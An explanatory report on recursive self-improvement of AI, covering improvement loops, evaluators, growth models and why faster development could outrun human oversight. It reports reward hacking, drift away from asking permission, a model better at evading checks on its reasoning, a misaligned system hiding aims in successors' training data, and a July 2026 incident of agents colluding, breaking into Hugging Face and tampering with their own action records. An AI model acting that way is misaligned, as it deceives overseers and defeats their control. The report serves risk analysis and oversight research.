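# Recursive self-improvement of AI systems: why it is feared and where current techniques fail

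## What self-improvement means and how an improvement loop works

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI systems, and each improvement helps to make the next. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". That term now means a feedback loop in AI research strong enough that progress keeps getting faster without further human effort. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because a loop can keep producing improvements for many rounds and still slow down.

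Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of usage, and its most useful pair of definitions comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark's "maximalist" version is a system able to design its own successor autonomously. His "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the work of the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the stronger sense and adds, "We are not there yet". Its rival OpenAI, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The two companies may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing about the facts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve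 the ability to improve autonomously?* that on the loosest usage the process is years old, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

The word "self" is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" form, in which AI systems working as researchers develop other, better AI, from a "hard" form, in which a system rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. Anthropic's definition is strict about autonomy, but it fits the easy form because the improved system is a successor.

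In either form, the change has to carry over to the next round. According to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, a model that answers better because it had more computing time on a task does not qualify, since the model itself is unchanged when the task ends.

No disclosed AI system designs its successor unaided, but AI already automates significant parts of AI research, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first externally released model to be rated "High" for AI self-improvement on the company's own risk scale, the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rating is for capability, and the scale has a higher level, "Critical".

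### Once around the loop

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned and determine what text it produces. Training adjusts these numbers. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe an agent as a system that observes, chooses an action such as running code, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. They call everything around the model (instructions, tools, memory) the harness.

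Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs faulty software. Its engineers gather 1,000 faulty programs, each with a set of tests that a correct repair should pass. The agent proposes ten repairs for each program. An evaluator, here a computer that runs the tests, scores all 10,000 repairs, and 3,000 pass.

The company can train the model on the successful repairs, which changes the weights, or it can change the harness. For example, if the agent wrote a small tool for tracing crashes, and agents with the tool pass more tests than agents without it, the company keeps the tool. Either way, the new version starts again on the programs that remain broken. If it repairs some faults that the old version failed to repair, those repairs become new training material, which makes the loop recursive. The time one pass through the loop takes is its generation time.

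In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) divide the cycle more finely into four stages: acquiring data, selecting from it, updating the model, and refining answers when the model is used. Evaluation runs throughout. They require that the loop run without continuous human correction and that later rounds build on earlier ones, but they allow outside helpers, such as a test suite or a separate teacher model.

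A model that changes itself is in an improvement loop only if each round builds on the previous one. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them directly, without training, and that its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session began from the original weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), so the gains did not accumulate from one session to the next.

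Several techniques supply parts of the loop:

- Synthetic data is training material that a model generates, in place of material from people.
- Self-rewarding is training in which a model supplies the scores for its own answers.
- Self-play is training in which a model faces opponents or tasks that it, or a copy of it, has produced.
- Neural architecture search is automated search for the structure of a neural network, the layered mathematical function that underlies a language model.
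- Self-modifying agents rewrite their own code or harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) does when it keeps an archive of altered versions of itself and checks them on coding benchmarks.

A-Evolve-Training is the most autonomous published training loop that Chen and colleagues identify. Over four rounds and several weeks, with no person in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and training recipe of a model with 30 billion weights, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the top human entry scored 0.87. People chose the objective and the range of changes it could try, so it falls well short of a system that decides what its successor should be.

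### Better according to what?

An evaluator determines which outputs or changes count as better. It can be a proof checker, a test suite, a learned model, or a person. Without one, an improvement loop has no basis for choosing which outputs or changes to keep.

In the software example, the company wants programs that work, that are secure and that other engineers can read. The tests check only whether a program returns the expected output for particular inputs. The number of passed tests is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designers want. The loop selects on this proxy alone, so if one repair is clean and another removes a security check that no test covers, they score equally as long as both pass. One round of this may do little damage, but over many rounds the new versions inherit any flaws the tests miss.

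A-Evolve-Training ran into the problem partway through, when candidate models reached record highs on its internal measure but their external performance stayed flat. The system then changed its search policy and treated a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is encouraging, but the correction depended on having an external score for comparison.

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how much a loop can rely on them. The table follows their ranking from strongest to weakest and adds the software example.

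| Evaluator | In the software example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier, such as a proof checker | Software checks a proof that the repaired program meets an exact specification | Few tasks allow such a specification |
| Execution feedback | A computer runs the program against tests | A wrong program can pass, and systems eventually game any fixed benchmark |
| Learned judge | Another model reads the repair and grades it | The judge's competence sets the limit, and the loop can learn to please it |
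| Intrinsic signal | The model that wrote the repair states its confidence | Cheapest to obtain and easiest to game |

They find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, but they call it a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. One experiment they cite, the Mirror Loop study, tested the bottom of the ranking by running models from three companies through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside information. Changes in content from round to round shrank by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. Adding a single verification step at the third round made the changes larger again.

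A loop that ranks high can still be unsafe or unstable. The survey also covers work by Lin in which the performance of a model trained on code improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though its reward came from a genuine check of correctness. A proof checker guarantees only that a program meets its specification, so if people specified the wrong thing, the loop will reliably optimize for that. Chen and colleagues concede that their ranking takes the goal as given and does not help people notice when a goal is no longer worth pursuing.

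### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

The survey distinguishes types of self-improvement mainly by the role of the evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or process used to improve it, with no fixed external standard. The software agent is bounded as long as the engineers control the tests. It would become open-ended if it could also rewrite the tests and the rules for choosing between versions, and nothing outside the loop constrained those changes.

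Loops also differ in how much people supervise them. Chen and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who reviews every change, from a human on the loop, who audits outcomes and controls deployment while scoring is automatic. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review. A-Evolve-Training was closed, but it was still bounded because people had fixed its objective. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, is closer to open-ended.

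Nearly all the papers in the survey study bounded loops overseen by a human, while the gravest warnings concern open-ended loops. The risks of open-ended loops therefore have to be inferred from evidence about bounded ones. That inference could overstate the risks, because a flaw in a small loop may be easy to engineer away, or understate them, because the flaw may grow once no fixed evaluator remains to expose it. The survey also can't cover work that AI companies choose not to publish. Bounded improvement could matter a great deal by itself, since none of the theoretical limits that Chen and colleagues review caps what it could achieve with people choosing the direction.

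### Four ways a loop can go wrong

Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. For example, a software agent might recognise the test inputs and write a program that returns the expected answers instead of computing them.

Drift is a gradual, unintended change in a system's behaviour or aims over rounds of self-improvement. For example, if repairs take longer when the system asks for permission, and the evaluator rewards speed, each version might ask a little less often than the one before.

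A system is brittle if it performs well but fails when conditions change slightly. An agent that repairs nearly every program in its training set might fail when someone renames the variables.

A system loses transparency when people can no longer follow how it reaches its results. Transparency is part of a broader property called monitorability, which is how well those who check a system can follow its reasoning and actions. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning. The comparison does not show that self-improvement caused the change.

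These failures can occur together, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, adding tests makes reward hacking harder but doesn't prevent drift in behaviour that no test measures.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A note from METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, describes a paper in which nine economists use simple models of AI speeding up AI research to study whether to expect capabilities to grow faster. Such models can identify the conditions for acceleration, but researchers still have to measure whether those conditions hold.

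Experiments are the best way to establish cause, because researchers can change one part of a loop and hold the rest constant. However, their results may not apply to other models or tasks. Fan, Liu and colleagues tested one family of models, mainly on mathematics, and the three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, so a result at one model size may not hold at another.

An incident shows that a failure can happen in a working system without anyone trying to cause it. It provides little evidence of how often such failures happen unless companies also disclose how many times the same system ran without trouble, and they have reasons not to disclose everything.

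Observation inside AI companies provides the evidence closest to the process people worry about. METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and data from unreleased models, according to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV. METR concluded that AI was speeding up its own development but could not yet make very large, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. Such access is rare, and several things change in a company at once, so AI's share of any speed-up can only be estimated. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading companies on how much of the work AI does or how many improvements came from its ideas.

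Expert surveys show what informed people expect and how much they disagree, which is useful when there are no direct measurements. But many respondents rely on the same few published results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

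## When a feedback loop in AI research would run away, in theory

### Good's argument

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion fits into two sentences, which the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Forethought is a research group that studies how AI progress might unfold. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
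2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. Ord notes that Good assumes the design step repeats, with each machine building the next. But repetition alone isn't enough for runaway growth. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors score 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 200.

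For this kind of reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the paper by nine economists that METR's note describes, rejects Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It argues that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs, such as computing power. It also credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" while extending Good's argument.

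### More researchers against harder problems

Better AI adds research capacity, but research uses up the easiest improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to show how these two effects work against each other. The model holds the stock of computer chips constant and lets AI improve only through software, meaning everything apart from hardware, including training methods and data. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers.

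Suppose the second doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. If the third doubling takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but the work grows faster, so progress keeps slowing.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If nothing interrupted the pattern, efficiency would reach infinity eight months after the start.

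The tipping point comes when each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find.

### The growth equation

The toy model is a simple case of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

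The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time repeat some of each other's work and get in each other's way. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace of research.

The exponent β represents how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same team achieves.

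With a constant number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the usual pattern. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

AI changes the picture because it can supply the labour. Let C be the compute (computing power) that a company devotes to running AI researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

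dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δ C^λ is a constant, which we can call k. The equation then becomes:

dA/dt = k A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from better AI more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

Other authors, including Eth and Davidson, use r for a different quantity, λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Both quantities cross 1 where λ = β, but they generally differ elsewhere. For example, when the growth exponent is 1.3, λ/β is about 1.4 if λ = 1 and β = 0.7, but 2 if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3. In this report, r is the growth exponent and λ/β is the returns ratio.

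### Two worked cases

If k = 1 per year, A = 1 at the start, and r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 years.

With r = 1.3, the first doubling takes about 0.63 years, the second 0.51 and the third 0.41. Each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the model reaches infinity at 3.3 years.

With r = 0.8, the first doubling of A takes about 0.74 years and the second 0.85, and each later one takes 15% longer than the last. A still grows without limit, but it doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

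| Years since the start | A with r = 0.8 | A with r = 1 | A with r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 2,150 |

After one year, the accelerating case is only about a third ahead of the slowing one, a gap that a rough measure of AI progress could easily miss. By the third year, it is about 200 times ahead.

A loop below the threshold can also be fast. Eth and Davidson work through a case with a returns ratio of 0.7 in which the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. The exponent determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and k determines its initial speed.

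Eth and Davidson expect automation to raise that initial speed sharply. The compute that trains a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so a company could have far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and suggest that with automation it might double roughly every month or two. They add that this speedup could fail to appear at first if an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, because ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

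The equation can be useful even if no real quantity follows the curve to infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects one to, since growth would reach some limit first. A follow-up paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates how much progress would happen before then. They guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of packing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of packing in more than ten years' worth. Their model's inputs include the distance to the limits of software, which nobody has measured.

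### Why the time around the loop matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small discovery immediately made every AI researcher slightly better. In practice, a company has to run experiments, train a model and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord's main result is that the length of this delay, called the generation time, largely determines whether a loop can blow up.

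He replaces the continuous equation with one that moves in steps. If A_n is the level after n trips around the loop, and f(A_n) is the improvement from the next trip, then:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

The function f(A) = A² is well above the threshold. In the continuous version, starting from A = 1, A becomes infinite after one year. If each trip around the loop takes a year, A instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is very fast, but A is still finite at every date, because a finite number of finite steps has a finite sum.

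A blow-up therefore requires infinitely many trips around the loop in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

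Ord's theorem is that blow-up happens if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Generation times can shrink towards zero too slowly to meet the first condition. If successive trips around the loop take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time still grows without limit. Even very large gains cannot make up for a generation time that stops falling. The gains themselves can get smaller each time, as long as their sum has no ceiling.

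Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the program around a model in seconds, but improving pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

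He sketches a path he finds plausible. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Progress eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit on ability.

Growth can also outrun every exponential without blowing up in the continuous equation. Ord's example is:

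dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so A eventually overtakes any exponential. But log A grows only exponentially, so A is still finite at every date. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, A squares every 0.69 years, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Ord suggests that something like this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other.

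In the step-by-step model, this kind of growth no longer needs a special formula, because it normally results from rising returns combined with a minimum generation time. Ord's argument therefore weakens the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for dangerously fast progress. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

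His argument also makes the growth exponent harder to use as a warning sign. Whether a loop blows up depends on its behaviour over the whole path, so measuring a short stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up. If AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but the model would never blow up if that pattern continued.

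The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A growth exponent means little unless the scale is related to research output, so many of these models use efficiency for A. Ord objects that such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their ability stays the same. He regards the model as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

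### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers can try to estimate the returns ratio from history. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared how fast software improved in several fields with how fast the research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely heavily on its results. For computer vision, the median estimate of the ratio is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for four other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems.

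Most of these figures are above 1, and so are those cited in later work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though it notes that the data are limited and the models stylized.

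The data are a serious problem. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software research over time are rare. The computer vision estimate uses the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort, but Eth and Davidson point out that the average quality of those researchers may have changed. The estimate also measures the efficiency of training a model, whereas their toy model depends on the efficiency of running one. The range for computer vision includes values at which the loop would die out.

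A more basic doubt is what past progress consists of. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, but relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. This matters for the feedback loop because an AI that is good at inventing algorithms may not be as good at producing data. But Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help build the training environments that supply much of the newer data.

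Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are needed. Past estimates come from a period when people did the research and compute grew rapidly. Neither would be true of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The estimates make such an explosion credible, but they are a poor basis for confidence that one would happen.

### Whether compute would hold research back

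The growth equation assumes that a company with fixed compute can keep gaining from more AI researchers. But researchers need to test their ideas, which usually means training or running a model. A million AI researchers with only enough chips for a hundred experiments might spend most of their time waiting.

Economists describe this in terms of substitutes and complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other, and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

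The elasticity of substitution makes a large difference when one input grows and the other doesn't. Suppose labour and experimental compute both start at 1 and matter equally, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, total research effort rises about 30-fold and can keep rising without limit as labour grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, effort doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour could only double it. In the second case, an intelligence explosion on fixed compute would stall whatever the returns ratio, unless something else reduced the compute that experiments need.

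Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of state-of-the-art models.

The disagreement is largely about whether useful experiments have to be big. Eth and Davidson reply that if researchers can learn what they need from small models, any gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so they expect the bottleneck to slow progress without necessarily stopping it. However, if an idea can be shown to work only at close to full scale, experiments will keep requiring a lot of compute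 as long as leading models keep growing.

Experiments use a lot of compute today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went on final training runs, with experiments taking the rest. OpenAI chose that split when it had human researchers and a growing supply of chips, so we can't infer from it how well a company could do with far more researchers and no more chips.

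Training compute could impose a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured very large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would help only if there were enough compute to exploit it, so rapid algorithmic progress on fixed compute would soon stop improving results. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. An AI system with a fixed supply of chips could look for algorithms that suit small runs instead.

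Tasks that only people can do would create the same kind of bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of complementary tasks, so a shortage of work on one limits the value of work on the others. Better technology produces more research work from each unit of compute. It also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, an effect the efficiency-only equation leaves out. Extra copies of an AI researcher speed up only the tasks it can already do, while a more capable AI can take over tasks that were limiting the rest. The model omits shortages of training and experimental compute by design, so it can't show whether those would stop an explosion.

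Holding compute fixed is a simplification, because a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips. This gives Cunningham and colleagues further loops to add to their model. These loops could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. They would probably run more slowly than the software loop, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories.

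### How strong the loop is now

The growth equation describes the case where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how close the present loop, in which people still do much of the work, is to what they call "self-sustaining acceleration". They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a literal blow-up, a narrower meaning than the usual one.

Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

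(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

The returns ratio, λ/β, measures the return to research. One estimate compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. It treats both as tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1.

AI capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Historical data suggest that the response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. For the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

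They have almost no direct evidence on whether it does, so they make a rough calculation from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required Claude to make them about nine times as productive.

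A figure of 9% means that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by about 0.6%. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, the same improvement would raise research effort by 1% under the simple growth equation.

Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Total research effort also rises by less than the engineers' speed-up, because research depends on experiments as well as labour.

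The threshold is just as uncertain, however. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the present loop would meet it. Using the returns ratio of 1.4 from computer vision would put the threshold at about 11%, which is too high for the present loop. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which estimate of software progress is right.

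Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up development at Anthropic fits this trend, but AI can speed up development below the threshold as well as above it.

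Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily start a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and then runs into a part it can't improve. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double the software's speed on that chip. AI's progress could also accelerate only on tasks with results that are easy to check, including much of the work of improving algorithms, and stay slow elsewhere.

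Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. The comparison fits an experiment, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. If that pattern held across AI research, a company could not start a runaway feedback loop just by running more copies of today's agents. It would need agents that can find the harder improvements, and nobody has measured how quickly new models are gaining that ability.

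AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. They also propose giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute, which would directly test whether one can replace the other. Because such trials are expensive, they suggest first asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

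## Why faster development could outrun human oversight

AI development could escape human control if new systems arrived faster than people could examine them, even without a mathematical blow-up. Oversight here means people's ability to find out what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it.

### From speed to loss of oversight

Most oversight moves at a human pace. Testers need weeks to examine a model, company boards need time to deliberate, and parliaments can take years to pass a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, expects recursive self-improvement to speed up progress in AI capabilities relative to technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's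 ability to understand and respond.

Suppose a thorough safety review takes 8 weeks, and each new model starts helping to build its successor on the day it is finished. If a new model is finished every 26 weeks, the review ends 18 weeks before the successor is complete. Reviewers who find a fault can stop work on the successor while more than two-thirds of it remains.

Now suppose AI cuts the time between generations to 6 weeks. The review ends two weeks after the successor replaces the model. By then the faulty model has done all its work on the successor, and the successor is already helping to build the next one.

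If a review takes eight weeks and a new model comes out every six, one team would finish three reviews in 24 weeks while four new models came out. Hiring a second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two weeks after the next model came out.

Faster progress can also mean larger jumps between public releases. If a company releases a model every six months and progress becomes ten times faster, each release contains what would previously have been five years of progress. Ord argues that such jumps would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power.

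Developers depend on lessons from incidents. After some occurred in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour or aims that conflict with what developers intend). The company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

A fault can also pass from one generation of systems to the next. Ord warns that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all later ones. It might choose training data that gives its successor the same aims, and people might not notice if those aims were hidden in the data. Sarma and colleagues point out that outsiders could exploit the same route, because research agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to code, data and models. Anyone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence future systems.

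Finally, faster development turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If capability on some scale doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. A company that expects this has a strong reason not to wait for a safety review.

The delay in the invented example requires only that AI research speed up more than oversight does. To deliberately corrupt its successors, a system would have to be misaligned, able to influence training, and able to avoid detection.

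### The September 2026 paper

In September 2026, 22 researchers made a case for concern in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute, is the first author. His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also co-authors, so the paper isn't independent of their earlier work on a software intelligence explosion.

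By one estimate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate starts from a calculation that the company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that average gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

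If AI then did all the research, returns stayed at their historical level, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks, less than the 8-week review in the invented example.

Chan and colleagues argue that if people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. They add that using AI to oversee AI remains an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

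The main example given is an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it didn't result from accelerating development, so it supports only part of the argument.

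According to the paper, defences might also fall behind even if AI helped both sides. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI.

The paper predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. It describes an intelligence explosion as only possible, calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and acknowledges that productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold. According to the paper, the effects could also be milder, because AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, and because physical experiments and supply chains would still take time. The paper gives no probability for a loss of control.

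The researchers want governments to act urgently, above all to find out how far companies have automated AI research. InfoCom reported in its headline that they were asking for state control, but they present specific restrictions, such as limits on how fast capabilities may rise, as measures for governments to consider.

### Automating safety research

AI systems that accelerate AI research could also speed up oversight, which the argument from speed assumes will stay slow. If they cut the 8-week review to one week, it would end well before the successor arrived, even with only 6 weeks between generations. Two Anthropic projects have tested whether AI can do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

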